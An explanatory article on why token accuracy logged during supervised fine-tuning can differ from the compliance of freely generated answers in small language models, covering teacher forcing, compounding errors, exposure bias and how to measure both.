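# Token accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and task compliance in small language models

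## Token accuracy, compliance and the two stages of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained language model on example answers. The model learns to predict the tokens, or small chunks of text, that make up those answers. Developers use SFT to teach a model a format, a tone or a procedure. During training, the software reports token accuracy, the share of the example tokens that the model currently predicts correctly. Token accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well the model has learned the job, because a model may predict well over 90% of the tokens and still not do what the examples demonstrate when it writes an answer on its own.

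Take a model that has to turn customer emails into JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can read. The task calls for exactly three fields, and for one email the reference answer is:

`{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "order": "4471", "refund": true}`

Suppose this answer is 25 tokens long and the model predicts 24 of them correctly, for a token accuracy of 96%. The one miss comes after the order number, where the reference has a comma and the model's first choice is the closing brace. The scoring procedure counts the miss but supplies the correct comma before the next prediction, and the model then predicts `refund` correctly. When the model writes alone, nothing replaces the brace with the comma, so the answer ends there and a program that requires three fields rejects it.

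Those numbers are invented, but missing fields are a common fault. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), to extract data from web pages into JSON. Each request came with a schema, a formal description of the fields the answer should have. The researchers removed every training answer that did not fit its schema. On 2,714 test examples, the fine-tuned model's answers fitted the schema 91.7% of the time, up from 79.5% before fine-tuning, but they still left out about one field per answer that the reference answer contained. Some of those fields may have been optional, so an omission did not necessarily break the schema. The paper gives no token accuracy for the model, so its results don't show how far token accuracy and compliance differ.

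### How a model turns probabilities into text

A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, an introduction for researchers outside the field, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, the text so far is "The study found that", and a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of others. After the order number in the email case, the model might give 52% to the closing brace and 45% to the comma.

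A decoding method picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Two common restrictions exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share *p* of the total. Under greedy decoding, the email model omits the refund field from this answer every time, while plain sampling at temperature 1 would pick the comma in 45% of attempts.

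Whatever the rule, the chosen token joins the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the loop runs until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. This is free generation: the model writes the whole answer itself, each token conditioned on its own earlier tokens. In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt and $z$ for the generated answer,

$$z_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

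where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $z_{<t}$ for everything it has written before position $t$.

### What supervised fine-tuning trains

An SFT example consists of a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the reference tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, the comma at 0.45 adds 0.80, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum falls only if the model gives the reference tokens more probability.

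The term $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the *reference*, whereas the formula for free generation uses the model's own earlier tokens. Supplying the correct earlier tokens at every step is called teacher forcing, a method that Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, credit to Williams and Zipser (1989). They say it helps a model learn the relations between tokens and speeds up training. It is also computationally efficient, because the whole reference answer exists in advance and the model can process every position in parallel. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) uses this parallelism in a variant of the method that computes modified inputs for an entire answer in one extra pass through the model, however long the answer is.

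The drawback is that training never shows the model its own mistakes. Cen and colleagues warn that a model trained only on correct beginnings may behave unreliably when it has to continue from text it generated itself. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the same distinction in its definitions. During training, predictions are checked after correct text, whereas in the final evaluation the model continues from its own output and only the last token, which holds the answer, is checked.

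Many SFT projects leave most of the model's weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. It adds two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside a weight matrix $W$, and the layer then computes with $W + BA$, where $BA$ is multiplied by a scaling constant. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, the rank Brach and colleagues chose, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers beside 4.2 million frozen ones, or about 1.6%. LoRA changes which weights are trained but keeps the same loss and teacher forcing, so any cause of a gap between token accuracy and behaviour applies to LoRA runs too.

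### Token accuracy

Token accuracy is the number of unmasked answer positions at which the model's top-ranked token equals the reference token, divided by the number of such positions:

$$\text{token accuracy} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\right]$$

$M$ is the set of positions that count. Masking removes the padding used to make examples the same length, and usually the prompt as well. The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so when the correct token is a comma, the model scores 0 whether it gave the comma 45% and the brace 52% or gave the comma almost no probability. The loss is much higher in the second case.

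TRL, a widely used open-source training library, logs this quantity as `mean_token_accuracy`. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for fine-tuning with TRL, describes the metric.

A user of OpenAI's developer forum misread the metric in *Clarification on training_token_accuracy*, asking whether the accuracy would be 3/5 or 1/5 if the correct answer were "I love apple" and the model predicted "I do not love apple". Under the definition above it is neither, because the reference has three tokens (counting each word as one) and the denominator is therefore three. The model's first choice at the start is "I", which matches. Given "I", its first choice is "do", which does not match. At the third position the model is given "I love" from the reference, not "I do", and if its first choice there is "apple", the accuracy is 2/3. The model never generates the five-word sentence during this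 calculation, so the accuracy does not reflect that the sentence means the opposite of the reference.

Training libraries report token accuracy, rather than a measure of finished answers, mostly because it takes very little extra computation. To compute the loss, the software has already run the model over the reference answer and obtained the probabilities at every position. It then only has to find the most probable token at each position and compare it with the reference. A bug report for TRL, *TRL SFTTrainer 0.15 compute_token_accuracy error*, describes a case where this calculation failed. A fine-tuning method that inserts extra positions before the text had made the model's outputs longer than expected, and the user worked around the error by trimming the outputs inside the function that computes the loss.

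Free generation takes far longer than teacher forcing, because a 200-token answer normally needs 200 passes through the model, one after another, instead of one. Someone also has to write a test for the finished answer, since a general-purpose library can't include checks for each company's requirements, such as a refund field. The standard metrics that Hugging Face lists for SFT are loss, entropy, token accuracy, learning rate, gradient size and three counters of progress, none of which involves a generated answer.

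### Compliance

An answer complies if the model generated it freely and it meets the task specification. The compliance rate is the share of test prompts for which the model's answer complies. For the email task, the specification might require valid JSON with three named fields and no other text. Each answer is judged as a whole, so it gets no partial credit for having 24 good tokens out of 25.

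Compliance in this sense differs from correctness, and the two can come apart completely. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave school-level maths problems to Gemma 2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with a short prompt asking for JSON. The model solved 88.4% of the problems. The share of answers that a program could read was 0%, because the model wrapped every one in the formatting marks that set off code in a chat window. (Galeone and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so this is a fault of the model's existing habits.)

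The reverse fault, a valid format with wrong content, is at least as common and harder to notice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that models met the schema more than 97% of the time, but 17% to 31% of the values they filled in were wrong. Brach and colleagues found the same problem in their own training data. Their reference answers came from a larger model, GPT-5-nano, and all fitted the schema, but when three of the researchers checked 100 test examples against the web pages, they changed 31.7% of the values. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, treats "wrong answer, valid schema" as a separate class of error and notes that asking the model to try again can repair broken JSON but not a well-formed wrong answer. An answer with the wrong order number complies with a specification that covers only form, but not with one that also requires the right number.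 A compliance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of specification the checker enforced.

Specifications can govern a model's conduct as well as the format of its output. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives a model that uses software tools separate scores for following a prescribed procedure and for answering correctly. At the start of one training run, the averages were 0.511 for procedure and 0.296 for correctness. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), compliance means obeying a constraint instilled by training, tested on 100 dishes. The untrained model complied 4.0% of the time, and the model after SFT 89.7%. SFT can therefore teach the behaviour behind the tokens, not only imitation of tokens.

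Safety researchers often use "compliance" in yet another sense, to mean doing what a user asks even when the request is harmful. In this sense, a high compliance rate is undesirable. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) therefore treats non-compliance as a skill to teach. Its training data for models that handle images and text, one of them with 3 billion parameters, includes unsafe requests and questions built on false premises. Defining compliance as following the specification rather than the user's wishes removes the conflict between these senses, because a refusal that the specification requires then counts as compliance.

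### Reinforcement learning as a second stage

SFT is often only the first step. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Cen and colleagues describe the usual order, in which SFT produces a starting model and RL refines it. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) follows this order with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Its reward for a maths problem depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. A reward can also be a compliance check, in which case the email model would get no reward for the answer without a refund field, however many of the other tokens matched the reference.

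SFT usually comes before RL, but it doesn't have to. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) puts RL first and then uses SFT to restrict the output to the required fields. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, present SFT and RL as competing strategies for the same task. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model produced valid JSON for 28.5% of test schemas before training, 56.5% after SFT and 72.5% with RL. When RL comes second, a developer has to choose which SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to start it from, and token accuracy is the metric already available.

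### Small models and narrow jobs

"Small" has no agreed boundary. A limit of about 8 billion parameters covers most models that a company can fine-tune and run on modest hardware, though Galeone and colleagues include a 9-billion-parameter model in the tier that firms deploy to save money. Running a model in-house also keeps private data within the company. Small models tend to be used for narrow tasks. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), for example, used LoRA to fine-tune models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters for one task, extracting merchant details from bank transactions into ten fixed JSON fields.

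Narrow training suits these models because they are weakest at output format. In *VAREX* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, formatting failures lowered the scores of models below 4 billion parameters more than difficulty reading the page did. A 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for extraction avoided these failures and reached 90.8% exact matches when tested in its own output format.

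## Theory: why correct next-token predictions need not add up to a compliant answer

Under greedy decoding, a model's free answer matches its teacher-forced predictions up to the first mistake, because until then the model has written the same text that teacher forcing supplies. After that mistake, as in the email example, token accuracy measures predictions at positions the model might never have reached on its own.

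The share of test answers for which the model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, including the end token, therefore exactly equals the share it reproduces word for word under greedy decoding. Token accuracy doesn't measure this share, because it counts wrong predictions across all answers and divides by the total number of tokens. Word-for-word reproduction is also a stricter standard than compliance, since several different answers may meet the same specification.

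### Most tokens decide nothing

A token is decisive if its value determines whether the answer complies. In a JSON answer of 120 tokens, the only decisive ones might be the six that make up an order number and a refund flag. The other 114 might be braces, quotation marks, field names and a polite note to the customer. A model that gets only the six decisive tokens wrong has a token accuracy of 95%. Its compliance rate is 0%, because when it generates an answer itself, it follows the reference up to the first decisive token and then gets that token wrong. A model that instead gets six tokens of the polite note wrong also has a token accuracy of 95%, but all its answers may comply.

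If every answer contains one wrong token that makes it non-compliant, compliance is 0%. Token accuracy can still be as high as 99.2% for 120-token answers (119 of 120 tokens correct) and 99.9% for 1,000-token answers.

The SFT loss also gives each token one term, whether it is a brace or an order number. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that this harms training as well as the score. They say that easy, frequent tokens account for most of the weight updates, leaving too little for the rare tokens that determine whether the reasoning is right. They call this gradient starvation. They propose multiplying each token's term in the loss by a priority weight, which can be zero for tokens the model already predicts well and negative for content it should unlearn.

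Shen and colleagues' position paper argues for gradient starvation but does not measure it. Under the log loss, the gradient on a reference token's own score has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the 114 easy tokens each have a probability of 0.90 and the six decisive ones 0.40, these magnitudes total 11.4 for the easy tokens and 3.6 for the decisive ones. Once the easy tokens reach 0.99, their total falls to about 1.1 and the decisive tokens dominate. Starvation is therefore plausible early in training, or in a run that stops early. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the *average* easy token produces a far larger gradient than the average hard one, which is difficult to reconcile with the log loss.

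### Small error rates over long answers

If a model predicts each token correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reproduces a 100-token reference exactly with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the general formula, in which a model with an error rate of $\epsilon$ at every position matches an answer of $L$ tokens exactly with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^L$. For 200 tokens at a 1% error rate, the paper puts the chance of at least one error at 86%.

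The 37% is a poor forecast because errors are unlikely to be independent. Across 100 test answers of 100 tokens each, a token accuracy of 99% means 100 misses, however they are distributed. If every answer contains one miss, the model reproduces none of them exactly. If one very odd email accounts for all 100 misses, it reproduces the other 99 exactly.

Compliance can be higher than 37%, since an answer that differs from the reference may still comply, or lower if the misses are spread across many answers and fall on decisive tokens. A cruder lower bound holds without assuming independence. If every reference answer complies, the greedy compliance rate is at least $1-L\epsilon$, because the share of answers containing a miss can't exceed the average number of misses per answer. For 100-token answers, this bound is zero at 99% accuracy and 90% at 99.9%.

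The compounding formula is more informative when applied to the decisive tokens alone. Suppose the model gets each of the six decisive tokens right 90% of the time and each of the other 114 right 99.5% of the time. Token accuracy is then 99.0%. If errors are independent and those on the other 114 tokens don't affect compliance, the probability of a compliant answer is $0.9^6$, or 53%.

All of this concerns the chance of a first mistake. What happens after it is the subject of an older result from robotics and game playing. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn to copy an expert's decisions from recorded examples, and one of their test problems was a car-racing game. A program that steers slightly wrong soon faces views of the track that the expert's recordings never showed. For a language model, the situation is the text so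 far and the decision is the next token. Their theorem bounds the total cost $J$ of the learned behaviour $\pi$ over $T$ steps, compared with the expert's behaviour $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner decides differently from the expert, averaged over the situations *the expert* meets, so it corresponds to one minus token accuracy. The theorem assumes that the penalty at each step lies between 0 and 1, and it does not assume that the learner can recover from a mistake. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most $T\epsilon$. After leaving it, the learner could incur the full penalty at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying these two bounds gives $T^2\epsilon$.

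At a 1% error rate over 100 steps the bound is 100 extra mistakes in 100 steps, which is no information at all. An actual worst case is milder but still bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) whose expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

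With the same 1% and 100 steps, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with one when the learner always sees the correct previous output. The formula applies to a string of ones and zeros in which each digit depends on the digit before, so one slip makes every later digit wrong until a second slip makes the digits correct again.

In most text, a wrong token does less damage than that. Ross and colleagues also prove that if a single wrong decision adds at most $u$ to the cost of finishing the task when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to length. In this bound, $\epsilon$ has to be the error rate in the situations that *the learner's* own decisions lead to, which token accuracy does not measure. Their training method, DAgger, collects those situations by letting the learner act, then asks the expert what it should have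 done in each.

Compliance is also judged once for the whole answer rather than summed over tokens, which removes one factor of $T$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows this by writing the older bound in terms of $R$, the maximum total reward for a task. The shortfall in reward is then at most proportional to $RT\epsilon$. With $R=1$ for pass or fail, this has the same form as the crude limit above.

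Foster and colleagues' own result is more favourable to supervised training. They consider a learner that uses the log loss, as SFT does, and applies the same weights at every step, as a language model does. If some setting of its weights reproduces the expert, and the expert always decides the same way in the same situation, the shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is of the order of $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of behaviours the learner could represent. Length does not appear in this expression. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Length also mattered little in text generation, though they call those results more nuanced. Human-written answers do not meet the condition that the expert always decides the same way, because people word the same reply differently. For experts that vary like this, Foster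 and colleagues show that quadratic growth with length can return when penalties add up over the steps.

These results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's because they address a different question. Foster and colleagues study how well a model can learn from a given number of examples, while Ross and Bagnell study how badly a model can perform on its own despite a given error rate on the expert's path. Ross and Bagnell's question is the relevant one for a developer who has only the token accuracy of a finished checkpoint.

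### A skill that teacher forcing never taught

The compounding argument assumes that the model has learned to predict well and only makes errors when it generates text. If so, a program that checks the answer during generation and backtracks after an error might correct it. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a worse case, in which training never teaches the model the skill but token accuracy is still high.

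Their example is a puzzle on a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths, or arms, lead out from a central start node. The prompt lists all the links between nodes in random order, then gives the start and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The answer is the list of nodes from the start to the goal. Node numbers change from graph to graph, so memorising earlier answers doesn't help.

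Every arm looks alike from the start node. A solver can follow each arm to see where it ends or, more simply, work backward from the goal. Each node has only one predecessor, so the solver can follow the links from the goal back to the start, then reverse the list to get the answer. The only hard token in the answer is the first node after the start, because the model has to trace the whole arm internally before it can write that node.

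Teacher forcing makes the nodes after the first trivial to predict. To predict the fifth node, the model receives the correct fourth node, finds the one link leading outward from it and copies the node at the other end, without using the goal or planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has found this shortcut, the later nodes no longer help it learn to trace a path. Only the first node still provides a training signal for that, and the signal is all-or-nothing. A procedure that gets nine lookups right and one wrong still arrives at the wrong node, so the signal does not reflect how close it was. If there are $|C|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, the search for the right procedure covers $|C|^l$ combinations.

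In an idealised case, the puzzle has five arms and ten nodes to predict, and the model guesses the first node and copies the other nine. Under teacher forcing, it gets the first node right one time in five and the rest every time, so its token accuracy is $(0.2+9)/10$, or 92%. When it generates the answer on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it correctly to the end, so it solves 20% of the puzzles. The independence formula gives $0.92^{10}$, or 43%. With 100 nodes to predict, token accuracy rises to 99.2%, but the model still solves 20% of the puzzles.

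Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments roughly matched this account. They trained a small transformer and a Mamba model (a different architecture) from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a pretrained model with under a billion parameters. Each model trained on up to 200,000 example graphs until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the correct path about $1/d$ of the time, where $d$ is the number of arms, which is the rate expected from guessing. They also got the first node right about $1/d$ of the time. When given a randomly chosen first node, they followed that arm nearly 100% of the time in most settings, whether or not it led to the goal.

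They then removed the obstacles one at a time. When the training answers listed the path backwards, from goal to start, every node became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the models had nothing to copy from. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new puzzles, including the first node. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this method did not work consistently, but still counts it as evidence that teacher forcing caused the original failure. The reversed-path result is more convincing because it shows that the same models could carry out the lookups.

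It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary fine-tuning. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their artificial puzzle to have one hard token followed by easy ones. They conjecture that a similar problem arises in story writing, where an author must settle on a backstory before writing the conflict it explains. Business formats can also put the hard step first. If a JSON answer must give a purchase total before the item prices, the model has to add the prices before it has written any of them down. Moving the total to the end would correspond to reversing the path in the puzzle. It is also a conjecture that small models fail on such formats for this reason.

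### Compliant answers that miss the reference

The errors described so far make token accuracy overstate a model's performance, but the metric can also understate performance. If the reference begins "Your refund has been approved" and the model's first choice is "We", as in "We have approved your refund", token accuracy counts that token as wrong even though the reply is equally good. Bachmann and Nagarajan's formula for compounding errors leaves this out by assuming one correct response per prompt, which holds for the path-star puzzle but not for most letters to customers.

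Variation in the reference replies limits token accuracy. If 60% of the training replies start with one token and 40% with another, and nothing in the prompt indicates which to expect, no model can predict the first token correctly more than 60% of the time. In a 120-token reply, a model might match the reference at half of the 60 positions where the wording can vary and at all of the 60 where it is effectively fixed. Its token accuracy would be 75%, but its compliance rate could still be 100%.

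Teacher forcing reduces the penalty for different wording, often to a single missed token. After the model misses "Your", the scoring procedure supplies it, and the model will probably predict "refund has been approved" correctly. JSON allows less variation than prose, though the order of the fields and the spacing between them usually make no difference to the program that reads it.

Token accuracy can therefore rank the less compliant of two checkpoints higher. In this example, the model with 75% token accuracy complies every time. The model with 95% gets six of 120 tokens wrong, but those six are decisive, so it never complies.

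### The dispute over exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on reference text and generating from the model's own output. Researchers disagree about how much damage it does. Shen and colleagues describe teacher forcing as a "comfort zone" in which a model never learns to recover from failure. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects exposure bias to the path-star puzzle, arguing that a model that hasn't learned the first node will probably get it wrong and then build on the error. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's analysis, however, the whole failure occurs at the first node and the model copies the rest of the arm correctly, so accuracy doesn't decline gradually.

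Teacher forcing has a good theoretical defense against the criticism that it trains for the wrong thing. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the probabilities of the reference tokens, each given the correct tokens before it, is exactly the probability that the model will write the whole reference when it samples freely at temperature 1. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that product, so lowering the loss raises the chance of generating the reference answers. A model that matched the distribution of reference answers perfectly would also generate from it perfectly. No real model does, so the dispute is about models that match it imperfectly.

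Machine translation provided early evidence that accumulated errors are not the main reason one half of an output is worse than the other. Translations by models that write from left to right tend to be worse in their right half, which many researchers blamed on accumulated errors. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) also trained models to write from right to left. If accumulated errors were the main cause, the left half should then have been worse, because it was written last. For German to English, the left half still scored 9.41 and the right half 7.83 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. In translations into Japanese, the right half was better whichever way the model wrote. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the grammar of the target language, since English tends to put the main subject early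 and the modifiers later, and Japanese does the reverse.

They concluded that the literature overstates how much errors spread, not that errors never spread. When they supplied the reference words during translation, scores rose, and in most comparisons the gain was larger in the half written later. Avoided errors may not explain the whole gain, because reference words also steer a model towards the reference's phrasing, which BLEU rewards.

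He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured the effect more directly. They trained language models on Wikipedia text and had them continue either a genuine passage or one the model had written itself. If a model's own text makes its later output worse, continuations of genuine text should be clearly better, and the difference should widen as the passage gets longer. On automatic measures the advantage was around 1%, and it did not grow between passages of 20 and 60 words. Human raters scored the quality of the continuations from 0 to 5. After 20-word passages, the averages were 3.74 for genuine text and 3.72 for the model's own. The difference in how well the continuation fitted the passage was larger, about 3%, but it didn't grow with length either.

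The models also recovered from corrupted text. He et al. shuffled the words of a passage and had the model continue it, and the quality of the continuation improved as it got further from the shuffled part. Replacing 30% of a passage's words at random, which corrupts it far more than a model's own errors would, lowered quality by about 10%.

This is good evidence against the claim that teacher-forced models never learn to recover, at least for fluent prose. It is much weaker evidence about compliance, because open-ended text has no decisive tokens and a continuation that drifts to another subject may still read well. In the email example, the premature closing brace makes the answer invalid even if the model continues fluently. Some mistakes in structured output, such as a field in the wrong place, are recoverable, so the effect of a mistake depends on the specification as well as on the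 model's ability to recover.

Cen and colleagues treat exposure bias as a current problem in fine-tuning large language models and propose two methods to address it. One replaces some reference tokens in the training input with the model's own, using a mixing probability of 0.2, but keeps the reference tokens as targets. The other has the model write an answer, then use the reference answer to produce corrections to train on. In one example, a model calculates 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000, and the corrected target changes the wrong 4 to a 2. The researchers report better results than standard SFT on summaries, general questions and maths. The improvement shows that training on a model's own text can help, but not that exposure bias limited the standard model's performance, because the second method also gives the model new targets.

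### What changes in a small model

None of these theories includes parameter count as a variable, so ranking the mechanisms by model size is partly conjecture. The effect of averaging depends on the task, because six decisive tokens among 120 are 5% of the answer for a model of any size. The number of acceptable wordings also depends on the task.

Compounding errors should affect small models more than larger ones if, as expected, small models make more errors per token on the same task. Assuming errors are independent, lowering token accuracy from 99% to 98% cuts the chance of reproducing a 100-token answer exactly from 37% to 13%.

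There may be a further problem when a model is too limited to represent the behaviour in the examples, a case that Foster and colleagues' favourable result excludes. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare what training achieves with the best that the given family of models could do. With next-token prediction, the result can fall short of that best by a factor that grows with the length of the answer. They prove that for any objective of this kind, the factor must grow at least in proportion to length. A small model is more likely than a large one to have this limitation, but that is an inference, not part of their proof. A narrow task makes the limitation less likely, since a model with a billion parameters may easily be able to represent a task such as filling in ten fixed fields.

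The case for expecting small models to have more unlearned skills is weaker. On the path-star puzzle, pretrained GPT-2 large guessed just as the much smaller models did, so extra capacity did not solve the problem within that range. A 70-billion-parameter model might already have the necessary skill from pretraining, but that is speculative. Self-recovery does not seem to require a large model, since those that He and colleagues tested had well under a billion parameters.

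## How to measure both on the same model

A fair comparison of token accuracy and compliance uses the same checkpoint and the same held-out examples for both, each with a prompt and a reference answer. The held-out set should also exclude near-copies of training examples, because a model may recite a memorized answer to an email that differs from a training email only in the customer's name. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* trained a model on 900 dishes to leave five ingredients out of its recipes. The 100 test dishes deliberately included cuisines that were rare in the training set, such as Filipino and Scandinavian.

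Both measurements should also use the model as it will run in deployment. This matters most for LoRA. To save memory, developers often train the added matrices (the adapter) beside a copy of the original weights rounded to 4 bits each, as the recipe study did. If the deployed system adds the same adapter to the unrounded weights, its model differs slightly from the one whose token accuracy was logged during training. The difference may be trivial, but developers can only find out by computing token accuracy again on the deployed version. This check also exposes cruder faults, such as a wrong scaling constant or an adapter that never loaded, which would leave the scores identical to the original model's.

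### Token accuracy

When computing token accuracy, the developer should mask the prompt and the padding but keep the end token that closes the answer. Some training set-ups also use the end token as padding. If the developer masks every padding token in such a set-up, the real end token is masked too, and the score no longer reflects whether the model stops in the right place.

The next step is to split the total token accuracy by type of token. In the 120-token answer from the previous section, 34 tokens might be template (braces, quotation marks, field names and the end token), 80 might belong to the polite note, and six are decisive. Token accuracy for each group takes no extra computation, because the software has already marked every token as correct or incorrect.

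A simple way to mark the decisive tokens is to mark the values that the compliance check compares, here the order number and the refund flag. This overlooks structural errors like the early closing brace in the first email example. A more thorough way is to test each miss separately. The developer inserts the model's wrong token, lets the model finish the answer from there and runs the compliance check. If the answer fails, that miss was decisive for this model. This takes one generation per miss, so it is practical when token accuracy is high and misses are few.

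Token accuracy is comparable between checkpoints only if they share a tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and a test set that is equally fair to both. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) did not use loss on held-out examples to compare models trained on different datasets, because part of that loss reflects how far the held-out text differs from each model's training data. The same objection applies to token accuracy.

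### Compliance

The compliance test should run under deployment conditions, including the system's full instructions and the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A pretrained model without further training may not have a chat template, and Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) did not score such models in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* for this reason. The score before fine-tuning therefore sometimes has to come from a version that already follows instructions.

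The decoding settings should also match those used in deployment. A repetition penalty, for instance, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which is a bad idea in JSON, where the same quotation mark must appear many times.

The stopping rule alone can determine whether a model appears to comply. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) asked OpenAI's Codex model to complete single Python functions. They stopped it when it began a new function, a class or a print statement, because otherwise it would have kept writing. A developer who tests with a rule like this but deploys without it will overestimate compliance.

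If the test limits answer length more tightly than deployment does, it understates compliance, because it fails answers that the real system would have finished. The developer should report how many answers reached the limit. Dropping those answers would overstate compliance, so the developer should count them as failures if deployment has the same limit and rerun them with a higher one if it doesn't.

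A program should check the answer wherever it can, because similarity to a reference answer is a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect programs written by Codex had considerably overlapping scores on BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference. They scored programs by running them against tests instead.

Programs that check answers can have bugs. The recipe study searches for the names of banned ingredients, ignoring capitals. If a search like this also matched parts of words, it would find "butter" in "butternut squash". Two quick tests catch many of these errors. Every reference answer should pass the check, and a few deliberately broken answers should fail it.

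### IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known public test built on programmatic checks. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions from a list of 25 types, such as "write in more than 400 words" or "refrain from the use of any commas". It produces four scores from the same answers.

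Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions it followed. If ten prompts contain two instructions each and the model breaks one instruction in each of four prompts, it scores 60% at prompt level and 80% at instruction level. The compliance rate corresponds to the prompt-level score.

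Each of these has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks it with the asterisks for bold or italics, the first line ("Sure, here it is:") and the last line ("Hope it helps.") removed, alone and in combination. The answer passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this lets some bad answers through. For example, an answer that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed. For a deployed system, the choice between strict and loose depends on the program that receives the JSON. If it strips the surrounding chatter, the test should too, and otherwise it shouldn't.

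On IFEval, GPT-4 in 2023 scored 76.9% at prompt level under strict scoring and 85.4% at instruction level under loose scoring, with the other two scores in between. Papers differ in what they report as the "IFEval" score. *VerIF* (2025) reports the strict prompt-level score, while the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) averages all four, which would have raised GPT-4's score by more than four points. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, uses a harsher rule and gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows.

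IFEval is now too easy to show differences between good models, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that many had overfitted to its 25 instruction types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 72.8% on IFEval after SFT but 20.7% on IFBench. A developer who trains a model on a list of rules should therefore test it on some rules outside the list, unless the deployed system will only need the listed ones.

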